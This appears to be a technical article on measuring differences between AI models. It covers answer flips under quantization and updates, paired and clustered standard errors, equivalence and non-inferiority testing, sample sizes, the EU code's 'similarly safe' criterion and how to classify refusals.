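When a tester scores both models on the same questions, each question falls into one of four groups. Suppose the baseline gets 700 of 1,000 items right and the modified model gets 690. These counts would produce those scores:

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 635 | 65 | 700 |
| Baseline wrong | 55 | 245 | 300 |
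| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The 65 items that only the baseline gets right are losses, and the 55 that only the modified model gets right are gains. Both are answer flips. With L losses and G gains among N items,

$$\text{net difference}=\frac{G-L}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{flip rate}=\frac{G+L}{N}$$

The net difference is −1 point, which may or may not be more than chance, yet 12% of the items changed.

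The two scores don't determine the flip rate, so the tester has to keep the results for each item. Totals of 700 and 690 are compatible with as few as 10 flips (10 losses and no gains) or as many as 610 (310 losses and 300 gains). If the two models' errors were unrelated, about 424 items would flip.

Flip rates also depend on what counts as a flip. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, and report that including them would raise their rates by 19% to 43%, depending on the test. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) count any changed answer. Their 6-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B scored 49.8% and their 8-bit copy 49.5%, but the two gave different answers to 15.8% of the questions. Many token flips leave the final answer unchanged, so both counts differ from the token flip rate, which Felicio found to follow total variation closely.

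Flips also occur between two runs of the same model if it samples its answers. If the model gets an item right with probability p on each run, two runs disagree on that item with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p is 0.5. A test of 1,000 items that includes 100 with p = 0.5 would show about 50 flips from those items alone, or 5% of the test.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Dutta and colleagues introduced flips as a way to evaluate compressed models. They applied six quantization schemes to chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi, with 6 billion to 70 billion weights. In their main comparison, which used seven tests, every scheme kept accuracy within about 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which stored the weights in 8 bits and kept the rest of the computation in 16, caused almost no flips. Some copies outside that comparison changed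 far more answers. On MMLU, an 8-bit copy of Yi-34B made with SmoothQuant changed 36.4% of the answers that the original had right.

Nearly as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This is surprising because a right answer to a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one way to become right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the top margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B had an average top margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Small errors from compression can reverse a narrow margin more easily than a wide one, so wrong answers change more often. In one 4-bit copy, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

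These rates alone don't produce an exact balance. If the original is right on 600 of 1,000 questions, the copy gets 30 of those wrong and changes about 53 of the 400 wrong answers. If a third of those 53 changed to the right option, the copy would gain about 18 right answers, for a net loss of 1.2 points. That is within the 2-point range, but an exact balance would require more than half of the 53 to become right. Dutta and colleagues expect better odds than one in three, since the remaining options are not equally likely.

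*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula. It concerns reward models, which score two responses to decide which is better. If m is the gap between the original's two scores, and compression adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to that gap, then

$$\Pr(\text{flip})=\Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with no gap flips half the time, a gap of one σ gives a 16% chance, and a gap of two σ gives 2%. The flip rates of six compressed reward models were close to this curve. In a further test, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B acting as a judge changed 6.37% of its decisions. The changes split 94 to 96, and accuracy moved by 0.07 points.

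Flips on multiple-choice questions matter more if they predict worse performance on other tasks. Dutta and colleagues tested this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, using GPT-4 to grade the replies out of ten. The original Llama-2-70B scored 7.43, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. All five compressed copies of Yi-34B also scored below their original. But two copies of Llama-2-13B scored about 0.3 points above the original, which they attribute to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also explain several of the lower scores, but probably not why every copy of the two larger models scored below its original.

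They also read the replies of Llama-2-70B and found obvious failures. When asked to list only books published after 1980, a 4-bit copy included one from 1954. They call this reading subjective, and they printed ten of about 30 examples with similar problems.

A low flip rate doesn't show that little has changed, either. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) compressed a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. Only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped, but the scores behind the answers could still move toward the scores the model gives when averaged image data replaces the real picture.

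### Volume and direction

People who run models on their own computers often choose among dozens of compressed copies, and many rank them by KL divergence because benchmarks take longer to run. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a model specialized for code. The team measured each copy's KL from the 16-bit original on Wikipedia text, then ran benchmarks in areas like coding, instruction following, tool use and math.

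Across all copies, those with a higher KL tended to have a lower average score, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlation was not significant for either model. The result was the same for 14 variants of the measurement, including some that used longer contexts or perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text.

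To explain this, they split the change in score into two parts. Volume is the number of flips, G + L, and direction f is the share of flips that are gains. The modified model's score is then

$$\text{score}_{\text{modified}}=\text{score}_{\text{baseline}}+\frac{\text{volume}\times(2f-1)}{N}$$

In the 1,000-item example, the volume is 120 and f is 55/120, or 0.458. The second term is therefore 120 × (−0.083)/1,000, or −1 point. If f is one half, the score stays the same at any volume.

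These are the rank correlations of KL with the score and with each part:

| KL compared with | Qwen, all 28 | Qwen, closest 17 | Devstral, all 41 | Devstral, closest 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Volume | +0.97 | +0.94 | +0.92 | +0.55 |
| Direction | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.86 | −0.41 |

KL divergence predicts how many answers change, even among close copies. It predicts whether they change for the better only when the comparison includes badly damaged copies, whose changes mostly turn correct answers into wrong ones. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that the task matters too, because a small deviation can make a math solution wrong, while code can depart from the original's wording and still work, since many different programs meet the same specification.

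They also tried KL on single prompts, using replies to programming problems. They paired one copy with each of five others and looked at the problems that only one of the pair solved. Picking the reply with the lower KL found the correct solution 42.3% to 49.4% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

The lack of correlation among close copies is less certain than the 0.00 suggests. Nikolić and colleagues set the close group's cutoff at a KL below which the correlation was no longer significant, so the definition guarantees part of the finding. They repeated the analysis with all copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But selecting by score narrows the range of scores, which itself weakens a correlation. The 95% intervals for the original close groups are also wide because the groups contain so few copies, running from −0.53 to 0.54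 for Qwen and from −0.63 to 0.33 for Devstral.

The authors work at ByteShape, a company that publishes quantized models, and 18 of the 69 copies are its own. The Qwen copy with the highest score is one of them, and its KL is almost four times that of the runner-up. A finding that KL can't rank good copies therefore suits the company. The paper lists every copy's KL and score, so readers can check how much ByteShape's copies affect the result. Removing its two copies from the close Qwen group changes the correlation from zero to about −0.28, which is still not significant for 15 copies. The close Devstral group, which has none of the company's copies, has a similar correlation of −0.24. There may be a weak relationship that neither group is large enough to detect.

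### Gains for one group and losses for another

Gains for some people and losses for others can cancel out in an overall score. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized copies on 13 tests of social bias. They matched each copy's reply with the original's reply to the same question. Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased.

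The 21% comes from a test of long conversations, where a second model, LLaMA Guard 3, classified replies as harmful or not. On some of the other free-text tests, only 40% to 55% of the changes it flagged were real, so the 21% may be too high. But 13% to 14% of answers also flipped on two multiple-choice tests that didn't need a classifier.

As with right and wrong answers, uncertain answers changed most often. When the original spread its probability widely over the options, 10% to 20% of answers changed, compared with less than 2% on most tests when it was confident. Copies stored at 4-bit precision changed behavior four to six times as often as 8-bit copies.

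The effects on particular social groups were much larger than the averages. Across all models, the share of biased answers about short people fell by 1.1% and the share about men rose by 1.6%. For the compressed versions of Qwen2.5-14B, the changes were −10.3% and +7%. The extremes for single copies were −14.1% for short people and +18.6% for men. Hua and colleagues describe a gap of up to 33 points within one model, but these two extremes come from different models, with 14 billion and 0.5 billion weights. The largest gap they report for one model in this comparison is about 17 points. Even with a gap of that size, a company could make its product less fair to one group while its overall bias score stays the same.

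### Whether a compressed model should copy the original's mistakes

Dutta and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a compressed model by its fidelity to the original as well as by its accuracy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Compression is meant to produce a cheaper model that can replace the original with little effect on its users.
2. Users see individual answers and never see the average score.
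3. Gains and losses cancel in the average, so accuracy can stay the same while users get different answers.
4. People use models for much more than any benchmark covers, so changes on a benchmark are a warning of changes elsewhere.
5. Evaluators should therefore measure how far the copy has moved from the original, and not rely on accuracy alone.

The third step is arithmetic, as the 1,000-item table shows. The first step holds for a company that replaces the model in a working product with a compressed copy, but not for someone choosing a first model for a laptop, who has never used the original and wants the best answers that fit in memory.

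The evidence for the fourth step is mixed. For the larger models, copies with more flips on MMLU tended to do worse on MT-Bench, but Nikolić and colleagues found no reliable link between KL and quality among close copies. Dutta and colleagues accept that flips are only a warning, and that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely resembles the real task.

The main objection to fidelity measures is that they count gains as damage. A copy with 120 gains and no losses has the same flip rate as one with 120 losses and no gains, even though the first scores 12 points higher than the original and the second scores 12 points lower.

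One reply is that many gains are lucky guesses. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, removed layers from Llama-2-7B and found that its score on Race-H, a reading test, went up. The pruned model lost 305 answers and gained 353 out of 3,498. The original had shown less preference among the options on these questions than on the ones that did not flip. They therefore proposed a measure called stability, which rewards a copy for being right or wrong on the same questions as the original:

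$$\text{stability}=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unchanged}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_i}}$$

Here s_i is the spread of the original's perplexities over the options for question i, and "unchanged" means both models were right or both were wrong. The exponential is meant to give confident answers more weight. But the average spread on Race-H is only about 0.001, so the weights are almost equal and stability is close to 81%, the share of questions that did not flip.

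The guessing argument also applies to right answers that became wrong. If the original model gave its top answers nearly equal probability on the questions that flipped, many of its right answers there were probably lucky too, so losing them doesn't mean the modified model lost knowledge. This is a reason to ignore flips in both directions on such questions rather than count them all as damage.

When a modified model gets some new answers right and some old ones wrong, the people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed. Suppose an accounting firm has checked that a model classifies its 40 usual types of invoice correctly. If a compressed copy gets three of them wrong, the firm has to find and fix those errors, and three new right answers about chemistry don't help it. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) makes a similar point about updates, which can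 disrupt later steps in a workflow even when average performance improves.

But this reply only justifies counting losses. Gains cause harm in narrower cases, such as when the firm's software already corrects a known mistake. If the original always leaves out sales tax and the software adds it, a copy that includes the tax will result in it being counted twice. Every change can matter to users who have such workarounds or must reproduce earlier results. Other existing users mainly need few losses, and the net difference is enough for new users.

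### Negative flips in model updates

Research on model updates had separated losses from gains before anyone applied flips to compressed language models. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, calls a loss a negative flip and divides the number of losses by the number of items to get the negative flip rate. In the 1,000-item example, that is 6.5%. Other researchers use different denominators, which can make the same update look better or worse:

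| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Losses as a share of all items | 65/1,000 | 6.5% |
| Losses as a share of the old model's right answers | 65/700 | 9.3% |
| Losses as a share of the new model's errors | 65/310 | 21.0% |

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) introduced "negative flip impact", which is the negative flip rate divided by the new model's error rate. The negative flip rate can't exceed that error rate, so it tends to favor accurate models. The division makes it easier to compare updates with different error rates.

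Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips, meaning problems that the old version solved and the new one failed, in six real updates of open models, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 points, but every update had some negative flips. In the five updates they treat as ordinary, the old version had solved 43 to 125 of the programming problems in the HumanEval test, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of those. Another flip was on a grade-school math problem about a teacher with 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, each with 15 students paying $15. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which is the total if the weekday classes are counted for only one day.

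Low confidence in the old model predicts such losses well on multiple-choice questions but poorly elsewhere. Sheng and Lu paired questions that the old model had answered correctly, one that the new model got wrong and one that it still got right. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the old model had been less confident about the question that the new model got wrong in 74% to 84% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. On the coding test HumanEval, the figure was 44% to 64%. The top-margin explanation therefore may not extend to long answers such as programs, which can fail because of one line that the model wrote with confidence.

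*MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% for some updates, and more negative flips when the new model is only slightly better. But some of its tasks, such as summarizing conversations, use a continuous score, so a slightly lower score for an acceptable summary can count as a negative flip. The paper also reports that training an adapter, a small add-on to the new model, reduced negative flips while mostly keeping the improvement.

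Developers can also limit losses directly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how Xie and colleagues train the new model to perform as well as possible while keeping the negative flip rate at zero or below a fixed limit. This protects existing users without penalizing gains. If the limit were 5% of all items, the modified model in the 1,000-item example would fail because it loses 6.5%, but a model with 40 losses and 80 gains would pass, even though both have 120 flips.

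Another option is to keep the old model available, but this can lose some of the new model's gains. Sheng and Lu simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. With the better warning signal, this recovered 29% to 40% of the lost answers in the three cases they highlight. But the old model also got wrong some of the questions that the new one had learned to answer, so only one of the three cases showed a clear net improvement, of 1.8 points.

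## Testing whether two models differ or are equivalent

In the example with 65 losses and 55 gains among 1,000 questions, the modified model scored one percentage point below its baseline. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result, so the true difference may be larger, smaller or zero. The standard error measures how much the result typically varies between samples of questions. Tests for a difference and tests for equivalence both use it.

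### Standard errors on shared prompts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imagined pool. If two models answer separate draws, the standard error of the difference combines their individual errors:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

For scores of 70% and 69% on 1,000 questions each, this is 2.1 points.

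When both models answer the same questions, the tester can subtract the scores question by question. Let d_i be −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 for a question that did not flip. Miller's paired standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

where d̄ is the average of the d_i, which is the net difference. In the example, 120 of the values are −1 or +1 and the rest are zero, so their variance is about 0.12 and the standard error is √(0.12/1,000), or 1.1 points. The unpaired error is larger because it includes the luck of drawing easy or hard questions, which affects both models alike and cancels in the subtraction. Separate samples would have to contain about 3,500 questions each to be as precise.

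Pairing helps most when the models are similar. In the example, the correlation between the two models' scores is about 0.72. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models from three families, and pairing reduced the typical standard error only from about 1.6 points to 1.3.

Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's clustered version adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

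$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where c runs over the groups. Suppose the 1,000 questions came from 200 passages with five questions each, and the five always flipped together. The test would then contain only 200 independent observations, 13 of them losses and 11 gains, and the standard error would be 2.4 points instead of 1.1.

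Real tests fall between these extremes. Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error of one model's score on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. These figures are for single scores, so a tester comparing two models still has to compute the clustered error from the differences between their scores.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equivalent"

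McNemar's test is the standard test for a difference between paired right-or-wrong results. It uses only the flips. If the modification had no net effect, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the tester calculates how surprising the observed split would be:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(L-G)^2}{L+G}=\frac{(65-55)^2}{120}=0.83$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.36, meaning that two equally accurate models with 120 flips would show a gap at least this large about 36% of the time. (An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 0.41.) The difference is not statistically significant. With 120 flips, the split would have to reach 71 to 49 to be significant.

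These results do not show that the two models are equally accurate. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −3.1 to +1.1 points. The observed loss of one point is as far from a true loss of two points as from no loss, so the data support both equally well.

Small tests make the mistake worse. On a test of 100 items, 9 losses and 4 gains amount to a drop of five points, but the drop is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.17). If "no significant difference" counted as a pass, the easiest way to pass would be to use very few items. Large tests have the opposite problem. With 6,200 losses and 5,800 gains among 100,000 items, the drop is significant (p ≈ 0.0003) but only 0.4 points, which may not matter.

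### Equivalence and non-inferiority

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester declares an equivalence margin m and starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), tries to reject a loss of m or more and, separately, a gain of m or more. Each test requires the estimate to lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin, which limits the chance of a false claim to 5%. With a margin of 2 points, the example gives

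$$\frac{-1-(-2)}{1.1}=0.91\qquad\qquad\frac{2-(-1)}{1.1}=2.7$$

The second value is large enough to rule out a gain of 2 points, but the first is too small to rule out a loss of 2 points, so we cannot conclude that the models are equivalent.

The same calculation is easier to read as a 90% interval, which has to lie entirely within the margin to show equivalence. Here the interval runs from about −2.8 to +0.8, so it extends beyond the 2-point margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end allows a 5% error, and the true difference cannot lie beyond both margins at once. A 3-point margin would have been wide enough, so the tester has to declare the margin before seeing the result. For the 100,000-item test, the interval runs from −0.6 to −0.2, so those two models differ in accuracy but are equivalent within 2 points.

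A buyer who wants a model that is no worse doesn't need protection from improvements. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, set out the one-sided version, called non-inferiority, as a choice between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: d\le-\Delta\qquad\text{versus}\qquad H_1: d>-\Delta$$

where d is the true difference and Δ the largest acceptable loss. Only the lower end of the 90% interval matters. The example fails this test too, because −2.8 is below −2. A model with 80 gains and 40 losses has an interval from +2.2 to +5.8, so it passes non-inferiority and fails equivalence.

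| Claim about the scores | What the interval has to show |
|---|---|
| They differ | The 95% interval excludes zero |
| They are equivalent | The whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m |
| The modified model is no worse | The lower end of the 90% interval is above −m |
| The modified model is better | The lower end of the 90% interval is above zero |

None of these tests can establish that two models behave the same, because they test only the net difference. Someone who needs the same behavior should declare a maximum flip rate that allows for the noise floor. The upper confidence limit on the measured flip rate then has to be below that maximum. In the example, the flip rate is 12%, and its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 13.7%.

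For a knowledge edit, the tester would look for a significant improvement on the target prompts and check that any changes on prompts that should stay the same are within a set limit. A fine-tune that improves one skill but weakens another needs a test for improvement on the first and a test for non-inferiority on the second, with a margin that matches the acceptable loss.

### How many items a test needs

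Suppose the true net difference is zero and a share f of the answers flips. The standard error is then √(f/n). To rule out a loss of m, the estimate has to lie 1.645 standard errors above −m. Chance may also push the estimate down, but 80% of the time it falls no more than 0.842 standard errors below the true value. The margin therefore has to cover both distances:

$$m=(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 f}{m^2}$$

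With 12% flips and a 2-point margin, n is about 1,855. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the requirement to about 7,420.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models*, an August 2026 preprint by Amogh Singh, uses this formula and describes the result as the number of items that gives an equivalence test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing when the models are equally accurate. That is correct for a non-inferiority test, but an equivalence test can also fail because the estimate is too high, which happens another 20% of the time, so two equally accurate models would pass only 60% of the time with 1,855 items. Raising this to 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, which increases the number of items to about 2,570.

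The test needs even more items if the modified model is worse than the original. If it is truly one point worse, only one point of the two-point margin remains, and the test needs about 7,400 items to show that the loss is less than two points.

A harder benchmark can need fewer questions. Singh found a median flip rate of 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on the harder GPQA, so for a 2-point margin the formula requires 2,164 questions on MMLU but only 749 on GPQA. Some benchmarks are too small for a margin this narrow. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and at a flip rate of 12%, even a non-inferiority test would need a margin of almost 7 points.

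### What published claims of equivalence report

Singh collected published item-by-item results for 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion weights. The median flip rate was 12.0%, about five times the median net difference of 2.2 points. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers had flipped in 128 of these.

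The comparisons come from two sources, an archive of models that volunteers had compressed (mostly from 2023) and a newer collection from one company, Red Hat:

| | Volunteers' models | Red Hat's models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net difference | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
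| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

Red Hat's models stayed much closer to their originals, but most comparisons in both groups were too small to show either a difference or equivalence. Neither group is a random sample of compressed models. The factor of five between the share of answers that flip and the net difference in accuracy also depends on the number of questions. If two models are equally accurate and 12% of the answers flip, chance alone gives a median net difference of about 2.3 points on 100 questions, a ratio of about 5, and about 0.7 points on 1,000 questions, a ratio of about 16. Singh notes that many of the tests were small.

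Singh also audited claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. Of 17 claims, 16 were eligible, and none of those had a margin declared in advance. Ten were expressed only in words such as "negligible", and six included a number measured afterwards. None of the sources released item-by-item results for the tasks behind its claim, though three did for other tasks.

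Five of the 16 reported too little for Singh to judge whether the test was large enough. For the other 11, Singh supplied a 2-point margin and estimated the flip rate from similar comparisons. By the formula above, ten had enough questions. The paper that introduced GPTQ used 1,838 questions and needed 2,010, though 1,838 would be enough if the flip rate were slightly lower. Requiring an 80% chance of passing the full equivalence test would raise the number of questions needed by about 39%, so more of the tests might be too small. Singh does not call any of the claims false. Most of these tests seem to have been large enough to be useful, but nobody else can check the conclusion without a margin and item-by-item results.

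In a separate experiment, Singh compared two 4-bit quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on four models and two tests. Singh drew calibration data from the same collection five times and gave both methods the same text each time. In 5 of the 8 combinations of model and test, the method that scored higher with one draw scored lower with another. On GSM8K, for example, the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by an average of only 0.58 points, but 17.7% of answers flipped between them.

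Some of these reversals are unsurprising. If two methods are equally good and the draws are independent, there is about a 94% chance that five draws won't all favor the same method. Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where the average gaps were small relative to the noise from having only 1,000 questions. The two on MMLU are stronger evidence, because calibration changed the scores there far more than question sampling would. Relying on a single calibration draw can therefore lead to choosing the worse method, as can relying on a single fine-tuning seed.

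Standard errors also don't account for changes in the scoring program. Singh tested five changes to the evaluation setup on an unmodified model. Each altered 0.84 to 1.59 times as many answers as compression did on average. Changing the answer filter had the largest effect.

Singh proposes that every claim of equivalence should come with five lines of information. For the 1,000-item example, they would read:

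1. Margin: 2 points in either direction, declared before the test.
2. Paired equivalence test: not passed, with a 90% interval from −2.8 to +0.8 points.
3. Flips and net difference: 12% of answers flipped (65 losses and 55 gains), for a net loss of 1 point.
4. Sample size: 1,000 items, compared with the 1,855 required by Singh's formula.
5. Data: a file with both models' result on every item.

The last line matters most to outsiders, because they can use the file to repeat the test with their own margin. Singh estimates that the file would be only a few megabytes for a few thousand items.

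### Repeated samples per prompt

When a model samples its answers, a tester can reduce the noise by asking each question several times. If both models answer each question K times, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat d)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

Here ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question, and the two σ² terms measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary. Collecting more answers to each question reduces only the contribution of the σ² terms. For a single model whose chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, Miller shows that, compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

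Sampling several answers per question helps more when a modified model is very close to its baseline. The true difference between the models then hardly varies from question to question, so ω² is near zero, and ten answers to each of 100 questions give nearly as precise an estimate as one answer to each of 1,000. But the 100 questions still have to represent everything the claim covers.

Miller also calculates the smallest difference that a test of 198 questions would detect 80% of the time. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces this difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. These figures use an ω² of 1/9, but Miller's assumptions give 1/12. With 1/12, the figures would be about 12.9 and 6.8, so the advice to repeat questions still holds.

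A tester has to average the repeated answers to each question before computing the standard error. Treating 10 answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent results would make the test look more precise than it is. Lowering the temperature can't replace repeated answers, because it changes the behavior under test. For example, a model that gets a question right 55% of the time may always get it right at a lower temperature. For one-token answers, the tester can use the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the sampling noise.

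### Many metrics and many models

If a modified model performs the same as its original on every slice, testing for a difference on 20 independent slices at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while the first two are significant under Holm.

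This correction applies to claims that something changed somewhere. A claim that a model is no worse on every slice doesn't need it, because every non-inferiority test has to pass. If even one slice has a real loss, the claim is false, and the test on that slice already limits the chance of wrongly accepting the claim to 5%. But requiring every test to pass makes it harder for a good model to succeed. If each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of passing, all ten will pass only about 11% of the time. The tester therefore needs more prompts per slice or fewer slices in the claim.

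The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models. Four models form six pairs. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and found at least one false difference in 19% of runs. With the Bonferroni correction, this fell to 4%. Another option is to first run a single test of whether all the models could have the same score, and to compare pairs only if it finds a difference. In the simulation, that first test gave a false alarm in 5% of runs.

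On real data, the correction reduced the number of significant differences among the 15 pairs of models from five to three. The six models, from three families, answered the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. One of the three remaining differences narrowly missed significance under a different but equally defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033.

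A team that wants to compare five modified models only with their baseline can test five pairs instead of all 15 pairs among the six models, which makes the correction for multiple comparisons less strict. If the team then releases the modified model with the highest score, it should retest that model on new questions, because when scores are close, the highest one is probably due in part to luck.

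### Who sets the margin

Hong and colleagues say that the margin should come from knowledge of the field, so that any smaller difference has no practical importance. A company that uses a model can judge how many extra errors it can accept. But the decision needs more care when a developer sets the margin and also benefits from passing the test.

This situation can arise under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and sets lighter duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers of such models don't have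 to update their safety reports every six months or publish summaries of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that they don't have to bring in independent evaluators.

The criteria are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). A developer first needs a "safe reference model", which either was on the market before the chapter appeared or has gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about this model and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. For each type of risk, the new model then has to meet three conditions:

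- The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

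The second condition resembles a non-inferiority test with the direction reversed. A higher score on a test of cyberattack skills, for example, means more potential danger, so the developer has to rule out an increase. But the code doesn't quantify the margin, and it doesn't set an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of questions.

"Negligible margin of error" can therefore refer to random noise or to the largest increase that would not matter. Suppose the new model has 9 gains and 4 losses on 100 questions about cyberattacks. Its score is five points higher, but the increase is not statistically significant. A developer could call the models similar under the first reading but not under the second, because the 90% interval for the increase extends to almost 11 points.

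Other parts of the code support the stricter reading. Developers have to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", so uncertainty should count against the claim of similarity. The code also lists large samples and measurements of statistical power as examples of how to show that an evaluation is sound, though it doesn't require either.

The condition has to allow for chance, because if two models were equally capable and their scores on ten benchmarks varied independently, the new model would score no higher on all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. But if the allowance grows with the noise, developers who run smaller tests are allowed larger increases. For a proper test, a developer could declare the largest acceptable increase on each benchmark and require the upper end of the 90% interval for the increase to stay below it.

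The third condition covers changes in disposition and safeguards that the benchmarks may miss. But it refers only to known differences, so its strength depends on how thoroughly the developer looks for them. The rule for choosing a reference is stricter, since it seems to exclude any model that skipped part of the full assessment because it was "similarly safe". This should prevent a series of small increases from adding up unnoticed.

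The developer decides whether the new model qualifies and has to justify the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. The code lets the developer choose the numerical margin, so the AI Office can check the decision properly only if the report states the margin, when the developer chose it, and the results for each question.

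## Interpreting a difference in refusals

If a modified model refuses fewer requests than its baseline, it may have become more dangerous or just more useful. It may also have lost so much ability that it answers everything with nonsense, which a careless tester could mistake for willingness to help. The refusal rate could fall by the same amount in all three cases. To distinguish them, a tester has to define a refusal, include requests the model should answer as well as requests it should refuse, and examine the responses that weren't refusals.

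### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a reply in which a model declines to give help that it could have given. Many replies are close to the edge of this definition:

| Reply | Example | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection | The user wants a threatening letter, and the model offers tips on settling disputes | Indirect refusal |
| Disclaimer, then full help | Complete instructions follow a warning about the law | Compliance |
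| Partial help | The model explains how a scam works but leaves out the script the user wanted | Partial compliance |
| Clarifying question | The model asks what the user needs the information for | Undecided until the user replies |
| Empty or garbled output | The model answers a request for an essay with one letter | Failure |
| Block by a filter | A separate program stops the request or the reply | Block, counted apart from the model's own refusals |
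| Inability | The model can't open the file it would have to read | Inability |

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test of refusals on biology prompts, sorts replies into five classes: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-responsive.

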